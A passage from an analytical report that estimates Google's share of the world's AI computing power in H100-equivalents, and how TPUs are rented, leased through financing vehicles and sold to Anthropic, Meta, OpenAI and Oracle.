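| TPUs at the high end of the interval | 5.8 | 20.8 | 27.9% |
| TPU estimate from before January 2026 | 4.1 | 19.1 | 21.4% |
| Google bought 5% of Nvidia's 2025 output | 4.7 | 20.1 | 23.4% |
| Nvidia total raised to match Huang's figures | 5.2 | 21.0 | 24.7% |

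### Chips missing from the world total

If other companies had about 800,000 uncounted H100-equivalents, Google's share would be one percentage point lower. Most known gaps in the data are smaller than that.

**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in violation of US export controls. These chips should not change Google's share. The world total already includes them because Nvidia booked revenue when it sold them. Epoch AI also assumes they came from smaller buyers, not hyperscalers.

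Counting smuggled chips would raise China's share from just over 5% to between 7% and 13%. At the top of that range, Chinese companies together would own slightly more than Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a separate estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China. This is consistent with a moderate amount of smuggling, but it measures where chips are rather than who owns them.

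Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips because the two companies make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. Omdia counted 1.5 million Meta chips in 2024, much more than the "hundreds of thousands" Epoch AI describes. But even 1.5 million chips as powerful as Google's small v5e would add only 300,000 H100-equivalents and lower Google's share to 25.0%.

Epoch AI's data omit older chips, starting in early 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for the other makers. These chips hardly affect Google's share, because they were weak and companies bought far fewer of them. All the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022, about 700,000, have only as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. If the missing chips included another 220,000 H100 equivalents from Nvidia and a million of Google's v3 TPUs, equivalent to about 124,000 H100s, Google's share would be 25.6%. *Estimates of GPU or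 equivalent resources of large AI players*, a separate analysis on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that production before 2023 makes little difference.

**Retired chips.** Epoch AI does not subtract scrapped chips from its totals. If every chip bought before 2024 were gone, the world total would fall by 1.6 million H100-equivalents and Google's by 0.3 million. Google's share would rise to 26%, because it bought a larger proportion of its computing power from 2024 onward than other owners did.

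**Unsold stock.** Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, equal to about 30% of its quarterly sales. Adding 30% of a quarter's output to the world total would lower Google's share by about one percentage point. The effect could be larger, because companies value inventory at its cost, not its sale price. At a 75% margin, finished chips that cost $21 billion would sell for $84 billion, and counting them would lower Google's share to roughly 22%. That is an extreme case, since a chip company's inventory also includes parts and unfinished products.

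Counting only chips in operation makes less difference. Epoch AI estimates that, if chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, including about 4 million of Google's, again 25%. If installation takes two quarters, the world total falls to about 12 million. Google's total and the world total have to be based on the same delay to calculate its share. Epoch AI's later estimate of 3.42 million for Google's running chips allows for delays of up to two quarters, so dividing it by 16 million would give a misleading 21%.

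### A common misreading

Several news reports have confused H100-equivalents with chips. A summary of a Financial Times story by Morris says that Google has "~3.8M TPUs and 1.3M GPUs". The technology site tbreak repeated these numbers and added them together to get 5.1 million processors.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 5.7 million TPUs by early November 2025, with the computing power of 3.1 million H100s, or about 0.55 H100s per TPU on average. To reach the equivalent of 3.8 million H100s by the end of the year, Google would have needed another 300,000 chips if they were all Ironwoods, or 750,000 if they were all v6e. It would then have bought between 6.0 and 6.4 million TPUs in all.

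The error is in the opposite direction for Nvidia chips. Google's 1.3 million H100-equivalents include many Blackwells, which are more powerful than H100s, so Google has fewer than 1.3 million Nvidia GPUs. If half of the computing power came from Blackwells and half from Hoppers, for example, Google would have about 910,000 GPUs.

Misreading 3.8 million H100-equivalents as 3.8 million TPUs is an easy mistake to miss because Google could plausibly have that many TPUs. The error grows if someone then multiplies the figure by Ironwood's ratio of 2.33 to convert it to H100-equivalents again, which would give 8.9 million, more than twice the actual estimate.

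### TPU shipments in 2026

Epoch AI estimated on 4 November 2026 that the 800,000 TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter had the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is an average of 2.5 H100s per TPU, up from about 2.1 in the second quarter.

If Broadcom shipped only Ironwood and the older v6e in the second quarter, that quarter's average implies that about 80% of the chips were Ironwoods. The third-quarter average of 2.5 H100s per chip is above Ironwood's 2.33, so either the quarter included some of the new TPU 8i chips or the rounded figures are slightly off. If an 8i counts as 5.1 H100s, about 50,000 of them, or 6% of the total, would raise the average to 2.5. If an 8i counts as only 2.55, about three-quarters of the chips would have to be 8i, which is implausible for a product that had just entered production.

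Rounding could explain all of this, because about 860,000 Ironwoods would also equal 2 million H100s, and Epoch AI describes its figure as "roughly" 800,000.

| Quarter | TPUs shipped | H100-equivalents | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 781,000 | 0.8 million | 1.0 |
| Q1 2026 | About 415,000 | About 0.8 million | 2.0 |
| Q2 2026 | About 485,000 | 1.0 million | 2.1 |
| Q3 2026 | About 800,000 | 2.0 million | 2.5 |

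The row for the first quarter of 2026 is a rough calculation from Epoch AI's estimates of 1.7 million TPUs over nine months and 310,000 Ironwoods in that quarter. It assumes the quarter's other chips were v6e.

Broadcom shipped almost the same number of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but their combined computing power was 2.5 times as high because the chips were better.

### Growth compared with the rest of the world

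A 2.5-fold increase in a year only keeps pace with the market. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, it grew about sixfold.

TPUs made up about a fifth of the computing power sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and, if worldwide sales followed the trend, about a fifth again in the third quarter of 2026. Their share probably fell to about 14% in the second quarter of 2026, when TPU computing power was only 1.6 times what it had been a year earlier. The doubling in the following quarter was therefore largely a recovery.

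TPUs' share may have risen partly because of timing. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July, and suggests that worldwide growth may have slowed between chip generations. TPUs' share could fall again as Rubin sales increase.

Measuring AI compute by peak arithmetic speed also understates its growth. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power measured by 8-bit speed.

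### Google's share in late 2026

Not all of the third-quarter shipments went to Google's fleet, because Broadcom also delivered Ironwoods to Anthropic. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 20% of TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 are direct sales to Anthropic. If that share held in the third quarter, at least 160,000 of the 800,000 chips went to Anthropic, and Google gained at most 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

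Epoch AI predicted in April that Anthropic would own 10 to 20% of the TPUs produced in 2026. It converted Anthropic's 1 gigawatt into about 600,000 Ironwoods and compared that with forecasts of over 4 million TPUs. If Broadcom delivers about 2.7 million, which seems more likely, Anthropic's share of Broadcom's TPUs would be 22%, close to the estimate by Kan and colleagues.

Epoch AI has published ownership shares only through the end of 2025, but its other figures allow a rough update to the end of September 2026. Chip sales had reached a total of 16 million H100-equivalents by September 2025. If that total grew 2.6-fold in a year, it reached about 42 million worldwide.

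Google started 2026 with 5.1 million H100-equivalents. Over the next nine months, Broadcom shipped about 3.8 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, as much as Google's whole TPU fleet at the end of 2025. The world added roughly 22 million H100-equivalents in that time. If Nvidia supplied 60% of them and Google still bought 9% of Nvidia's output, Google gained another 1.2 million. Google would then have 10.1 million, or 24% of the world total, if it received every TPU, and 9.3 million, or 22%, if 20% of the TPUs went to Anthropic.

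Google's share therefore probably stopped rising in 2026 and may have fallen by a few percentage points, even though its holdings almost doubled. The estimate leaves out any TPU 8t chips that Google received through MediaTek. Including them would raise its share slightly. If Google's share of Nvidia's output fell to 5%, its share of the world's AI compute would be 21 to 23%.

### Whether Google owns the most

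Microsoft, in second place, had just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 1.6 million fewer than Google. Microsoft would have led only if Google's TPUs were equivalent to fewer than 2.2 million H100s, which is 42% below Epoch AI's central estimate and far outside its 90% interval.

If the TPU estimate were as inflated as Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, Google would be almost level with Microsoft in AI compute. An error that large is less likely for TPUs because their estimate starts from reported revenue.

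Several smaller errors could also combine to narrow Google's lead. If Google's TPU compute were at the low end of the interval and Google had bought only 5% of Nvidia's 2025 output, Google would have 4.0 million H100-equivalents. If all of the Nvidia chips subtracted from Google's total belonged to Microsoft, Microsoft would have 3.9 million, still slightly less than Google.

Epoch AI is even less likely to have underestimated Microsoft alone by enough to change the ranking. To match Google, Microsoft would have to account for about 31% of Nvidia's data center revenue, instead of the 21% that Epoch AI assumes. In 2025 it would have had to spend roughly $62 billion on Nvidia hardware, or 56% of its capital expenditure of about $110 billion, which also had to pay for buildings and ordinary servers. Epoch AI separately estimated Microsoft's share from its capital expenditure and got about 18%.

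A larger Nvidia total wouldn't easily close the gap between Google and Microsoft either. Both companies own Nvidia chips, so their estimates rise together, as Epoch AI warns readers who compare its intervals. Microsoft's estimate would rise more because it owns more of the chips, but Nvidia's total would have to be about 70% higher for Microsoft to catch up, and Huang's figures allow an increase of only about 8%.

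Microsoft also rents compute from neoclouds, which the ownership figures exclude. Adding all of CoreWeave's compute would bring Microsoft's total to 4.3 million, still less than Google's.

Google's lead depends more on the choice of unit. Most TPUs sold before Ironwood reach their top 8-bit speed only with integers. Counting only 8-bit floating-point speed would reduce the estimate for Google's TPUs to between 2.0 and 2.4 million H100-equivalents, depending on how many Ironwoods arrived in the last two months of 2025. Including its Nvidia chips, Google would have 3.3 to 3.7 million, about the same as Microsoft. Google still leads when chips are compared at 16-bit precision.

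Google's lead over Microsoft was probably larger by late 2026. If Microsoft kept buying 21% of Nvidia's output, it would have had a little over 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of September, compared with more than 9 million for Google. Ironwood is equally suited to 8-bit floating-point work, so the choice of number format matters less for the newer part of Google's fleet.

Google ranks first in public estimates that include TPUs. Estimates that put Microsoft first, such as Omdia's count of Hopper chips, leave them out. Google's lead is well supported, but it depends heavily on Epoch AI's model. Most of the estimates that include TPUs come from Epoch AI, including a 2024 comparison in which it said that Google "probably" led. Network World opened its article with "It's official", although neither Google nor Microsoft had published a total.

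Google owns the most AI computing power, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, does not necessarily have more to use than OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented. Epoch AI converts this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and attributes 1.58 million to Google DeepMind, a difference well within the uncertainty of both estimates.

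## TPUs rented, leased and sold to Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Oracle

Until the end of 2025, every TPU that Broadcom delivered went into Google's fleet. Other companies can now get TPUs in four ways, and Google owns the chips in only one of them.

| Route | Who owns the chip | Who uses it | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental on Google Cloud | Google | The customer | Anthropic, Meta and others |
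| Supply through Broadcom | A financing company | The customer, under a lease | Anthropic |
| TPU systems sold by Google | The buyer | The buyer or its customers | Companies with their own data centers |
| Resale by another cloud | The other cloud, if it buys the systems | The other cloud's customers | Oracle's customers, from 2027 |

Since the second quarter of 2026, Google has reported revenue from selling TPU systems. Broadcom's accounts don't show these sales, because Broadcom first sells the chips to Google. An analyst who counts all of Google's purchases as part of its fleet will therefore include chips that Google has resold.

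Google also briefly owns some of the systems it sells before it delivers them. Alphabet's inventory grew by $10.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the whole increase was Ironwood systems, at $12,000 for each chip and another $12,000 per chip for the rest of the system, Google was holding about 450,000 TPUs for sale. That is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, more than a tenth of the AI computing power Google owned by then. The true number is probably lower, since Alphabet's inventory also includes phones and parts.

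### Anthropic's orders

In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Patel and colleagues estimated in *TPUv7* that Broadcom would sell 400,000 Ironwoods directly to Anthropic, in racks worth about $10 billion, and that Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud for about $42 billion. On that estimate, Google would own 60% of the TPUs in the deal.

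The $10 billion matches the order for racks that Tan had announced in September 2025. Anthropic ordered another $11 billion worth a quarter later, bringing its orders through Broadcom to $21 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that analysts at the bank Mizuho expected Broadcom to earn the same amount from Anthropic in 2026, and $42 billion in 2027. The 2026 forecast may just assume that Broadcom would ship both orders that year, so it adds little evidence beyond the orders themselves.

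Anthropic signed a larger agreement with Google and Broadcom in April 2026 for several gigawatts of next-generation TPUs. Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of that through Broadcom from 2027, according to the Broadcom filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, and the rest through Google Cloud, according to Verdict. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives a total of 5 gigawatts, which would leave about 1.5 gigawatts for Google Cloud.

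The 3.5 gigawatts depend on Anthropic's continued commercial success. Anthropic said in April that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so weak sales are unlikely to stop the expansion soon.

### Who owns the leased chips

Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own the TPUs it gets through Broadcom, but Anthropic leases them from the company that buys them.

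According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a special purpose vehicle (SPV) called AI XPV Platform borrows from investors, buys the TPU racks for the first gigawatt and leases them to Anthropic for five years. An SPV is a company that exists for a single transaction. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.

Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion, and Broadcom supports $30 billion of it. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It must then cover any remaining shortfall on the supported debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion is unsupported and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest supported portion.

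The SPV therefore legally owns the chips, Anthropic gets to use them, and Broadcom bears much of the risk that they lose value. The TPUs will go into five data centers that the cloud company Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic. Google's part in the financing is a promise to absorb some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can take over Fluidstack's lease. If Anthropic failed, Google would be an obvious buyer for the TPUs, so they could still end up in its fleet.

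The chips for 2027 will have a similar owner, a new SPV that will buy XPUs and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion of financing for the SPV in October 2026. Broadcom again guarantees part of the equipment's value.

Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Broadcom will lend it up to $42 billion of that, about a third, through notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. Neither company pays cash when Anthropic issues a note, because the notes only replace quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under an equipment lease, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

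Under that contract, Broadcom leases the equipment to Anthropic, but according to the banks' announcement, the SPV does. Both can be true if Broadcom signed the lease first and transfers it to SPVs as they buy the chips.

Whether Broadcom sells the chips to an SPV or rents them out itself could affect TPU counts. Broadcom can record the full price as revenue on delivery if an SPV buys the chips, but it might have to spread the revenue over five years if it kept them and collected rent. In the rental case, dividing revenue by price would miss most of the chips in the year they arrived.

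Anthropic's accounts also point to leasing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, for buildings and power as well as chips.

Epoch AI's usual rule for rented chips would count these TPUs as the SPVs'. But Epoch AI credits xAI with all of the Colossus 2 data center even though outside investors own part of it, so it could reasonably credit Anthropic with the leased TPUs. The choice affects Anthropic's rank among owners but not the estimate of Google's fleet, which excludes these chips.

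### Converting gigawatts into chips

At about 1,700 watts of IT power per Ironwood, 1 gigawatt is enough for:

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 1,700 watts per chip = 588,000 chips

That is 14% of the 4.08 million TPUs that Morgan Stanley forecast for 2026 and 17% of the 3.4 million that DigiTimes' forecast implies.

An operator has to plan for the highest load, so a figure based on design power suits this conversion better than a measured average. If the figure is off by up to 200 watts in either direction, the count would be between 526,000 and 667,000.

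"One gigawatt" could also mean the power of a whole site, including cooling. If cooling and other building loads add 20% to the IT power, a site that draws 1 gigawatt has 833 megawatts for computing. IT power is the more likely meaning, because capacity at the Fluidstack projects is stated that way. Their five sites have a total IT capacity of 1,428 megawatts, enough for 840,000 Ironwoods.

| Capacity | IT power | Ironwoods | H100-equivalents |
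|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt for the whole site | 0.83 GW | 490,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1 gigawatt of IT power | 1.00 GW | 588,000 | 1.4 million |
| All five Fluidstack sites | 1.43 GW | 840,000 | 2.0 million |
| Additional capacity from 2027 | 3.50 GW | 2.06 million | 4.8 million |

The figure in the last row is calculated as if the 3.5 gigawatts will power Ironwoods. Anthropic will receive newer TPUs, which should do more work per watt, so the actual computing power will probably be higher. Even 4.8 million H100-equivalents is almost as much computing power as Google owned at the end of 2025.

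Dividing the financing by a chip price gives a far worse estimate, because the money also pays for host computers, racks and networking, and perhaps for Google's design work. At the $12,000 Google pays for an Ironwood, $34.5 billion would buy 2.9 million chips, five times as many as a gigawatt can power.

Anthropic probably pays more than Google for the chips themselves. If XPUs make up 70% of Broadcom's earlier figure of $15 to 20 billion per gigawatt, each of the 588,000 chips costs $18,000 to $24,000. Tan's later figure of $20 to 30 billion gives $24,000 to $36,000 per chip, although that figure may refer to newer chips. Dividing Anthropic's payments by Google's price would overestimate the number of TPUs by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

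### When the first gigawatt arrives

Broadcom said that it was deploying the first gigawatt in 2026, but the financing runs past that year. According to Epoch AI, investors release their money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and the SPV will have received about $24 billion, or 70% of the $34.5 billion, by summer 2027. If payments keep pace with deliveries, nearly a third of the racks will arrive after that.

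Anthropic's third-quarter results also suggest that much of the capacity was not yet running. The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts, about half of its total bill for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic said these contracts cost significantly more than long-term ones. It would have had less reason to pay those prices if it already had a full gigawatt of leased TPUs.

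Broadcom ships chips before they are running in racks, so it may still have shipped most of the chips for the gigawatt in 2026. If it shipped 70% of them that year, Anthropic's share of Broadcom's 2026 TPUs would be 15% instead of 22%.

The 3.5 gigawatts will take even longer. At $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, the $63 billion of financing would pay for 2.1 to 3.2 gigawatts of Broadcom's products. Anthropic or its partners will have to raise more money for the rest.

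The $125.2 billion lease is consistent with 3.5 gigawatts at about $36 billion per gigawatt. Reports on Anthropic's IPO filing also put its TPU leases through Broadcom at $161.2 billion in total. The $36 billion difference is what the first gigawatt would cost at the same rate, so the larger figure probably combines the two leases.

### What Anthropic rents from Google Cloud

Anthropic's filings have given several figures for its commitment to Google Cloud. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as first submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, put the commitment at $114.5 billion. The company amended the form repeatedly before its shares began trading in November, and Rijo reports that the amendment of 2 November raised the figure to $121.3 billion.

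Anthropic's spending commitment to Google is a minimum for the period from April 2026 to July 2033 (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If Anthropic uses less, it must pay Google the difference. Anthropic's IPO filing also mentions further TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 to 150 billion, which isn't included in its table of obligations. The table therefore omits about half of what Anthropic may spend on Google's TPUs.

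The minimum averages $16.5 billion a year. Patel and colleagues estimate $42 billion for 600,000 TPUs, which is $70,000 per chip, or $14,000 a year if the contract lasts five years. At that rate, $16.5 billion a year would rent about 1.2 million Ironwoods, with the computing power of 2.7 million H100s. The actual number is probably lower, because newer TPUs should cost more per chip and some of the money may pay for storage and other services.

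These TPUs will raise Google's total without adding to what Google DeepMind can use.

Leasing TPUs may not be cheaper for Anthropic than renting them. Renting from Google Cloud costs $1.60 per chip-hour, by Patel and colleagues' figures. Leasing costs about $1.40 per chip-hour at $36 billion per gigawatt, but Anthropic also has to pay Fluidstack for the buildings. Leasing gives Anthropic more capacity than Google could supply from its own data centers, which may matter more to Anthropic than the price.

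Anthropic could also start buying chips. It sold 956 million shares at $83 each in its public offering (Anthropic, 2026), raising about $79 billion before fees. That would pay for two gigawatts of TPU systems at the price of the first gigawatt. But Anthropic has already promised its infrastructure suppliers $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

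### Meta, OpenAI and Oracle

The evidence for the other three companies is much thinner than for Anthropic, and none of it gives a number of chips.

**Meta** rents TPUs from Google and may also buy them. The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was discussing two deals with Google, one to rent TPUs from Google Cloud in 2026 and another to install TPUs in its own data centers from 2027. In February 2026 it reported that Meta had signed a multiyear rental agreement worth billions of dollars and was still discussing a purchase. Google owns the rented chips, but a purchase would move chips from its fleet to Meta's.

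**OpenAI** said in mid-2025 that it was testing TPUs but had no plans to use them on a large scale. The Information reported in October 2026 that OpenAI planned to buy them. A reported plan is weaker evidence than a signed contract, and OpenAI could still decide to rent.

The gigawatts of chips that Broadcom plans to deliver to OpenAI in 2027 and 2028 are for OpenAI's own design, Jalapeño, and are not TPUs. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone also want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment for AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, by the end of 2028. Counting all of that capacity as TPUs would greatly overstate how many TPUs Google's customers will have.

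**Oracle** plans to offer the TPU 8t and TPU 8i to its cloud customers from 2027. If Oracle buys the systems, it will own the chips. It could also resell access to TPUs in Google's data centers, which Google would still own.

OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI rented TPUs from Oracle, the same chips could appear in Broadcom's sales to Google, Google's sales to Oracle and OpenAI's contract with Oracle. Adding the three together would count those chips three times.

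### Forecasts of outside sales

Evercore ISI forecasts that TPU sales to outside customers will reach $113 billion in 2028. To estimate how many chips that is, an analyst needs a price for a complete system.

Morgan Stanley estimated in December 2025 that every 500,000 TPUs sold to outside data centers would add about $13 billion to Google's revenue in 2027, or $26,000 per TPU. Dividing Evercore's $113 billion by this price gives 4.3 million TPUs, about a third of the 12 to 15 million that Fubon says Google wants in 2028.

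The number of chips will probably be lower, because the ninth-generation TPU expected by then has more dies and should cost more. At $50,000 each, 2.3 million chips would bring in the same revenue.

Both forecasts depend on deals that Google has not yet signed and on chips that TSMC and Intel have not yet packaged. They are also hard to compare with Broadcom's forecasts, because Broadcom's revenue includes the chips it supplies for Anthropic's leases, while Google may count only the systems it sells itself.

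### Who used the computing power at the end of 2025

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that five leading AI developers used at the end of 2025, whether owned or rented.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle and other clouds |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
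| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google and other clouds |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used 32% of the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned. Even at the top of the estimate's interval, the share is only about half. The interval is wider than OpenAI's because Epoch AI had to guess how Google divides its computing power.

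Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents include compute from all of its suppliers, and only part came from TPUs. If the million Trainium2 chips that Amazon says run Anthropic's models were all in use by then, they would have supplied about 670,000. That would leave about 520,000 for Google's TPUs and Nvidia chips from any supplier, so Anthropic would have used at most 15% of the 3.42 million that Google had running. At the top of the interval for Anthropic's total, the limit would be 31%.

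The first gigawatt of leased TPUs would more than double Anthropic's computing power, from 1.19 million to about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, not counting any new capacity from Amazon, Google Cloud or SpaceX. If Google DeepMind still used 32% of the computing power Google owned in late September 2026, it had about 3 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic could have nearly as much computing power as Google DeepMind once the leased TPUs are running, and much of it would come from Google-designed chips.

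Anthropic uses more of its computing power to build models than to serve them. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 paid for serving customers. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Outside companies are therefore using TPUs to train competitors to Gemini as well as to run them.

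### How Google's share can fall while TPUs gain

TPUs' share of the world's AI compute can grow in the same year that Google's own share shrinks. Suppose the world adds 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, of which 7 million are TPUs. Outside owners receive 30% of those TPUs, or 2.1 million, and Google buys another 1.5 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. These round numbers are illustrative, but they are close to the trends in shipments up to September.

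| Millions of H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Added in 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World total | 20.1 | 30.0 | 50.1 |
| All TPUs | 3.8 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| TPUs that Google owns | 3.8 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| Nvidia chips that Google owns | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Google's total | 5.1 | 6.4 | 11.5 |
| TPUs' share of the world total | 18.9% | 23.3% | 21.6% |
| Google's share of the world total | 25.4% | 21.3% | 23.0% |

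Google's holdings more than double, but its share of global AI compute falls by over two percentage points, while the share made up of TPUs rises by almost three. If Google had kept every TPU, its share would have risen to 27.1%. Its actual share is about four points lower, entirely because TPUs equivalent to 2.1 million H100s went to other owners.

Google needs to add about 7.6 million H100-equivalents to keep its share of global AI compute at 25.4%. With 1.5 million from Nvidia, it has to keep 6.1 million of the 7 million H100-equivalents in TPUs, so its share falls if outside owners take more than about 13% of the year's TPU computing power. Anthropic's leases alone would probably exceed that if Broadcom ships most of the first gigawatt within the year.

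Rentals don't affect this calculation. If Google rented 2 million of its 8.7 million H100-equivalents of TPUs to Anthropic and Meta, it would still own 23.0% of the world's AI compute. It would have 9.5 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, or 19% of the world total, left for its own work and its other customers.
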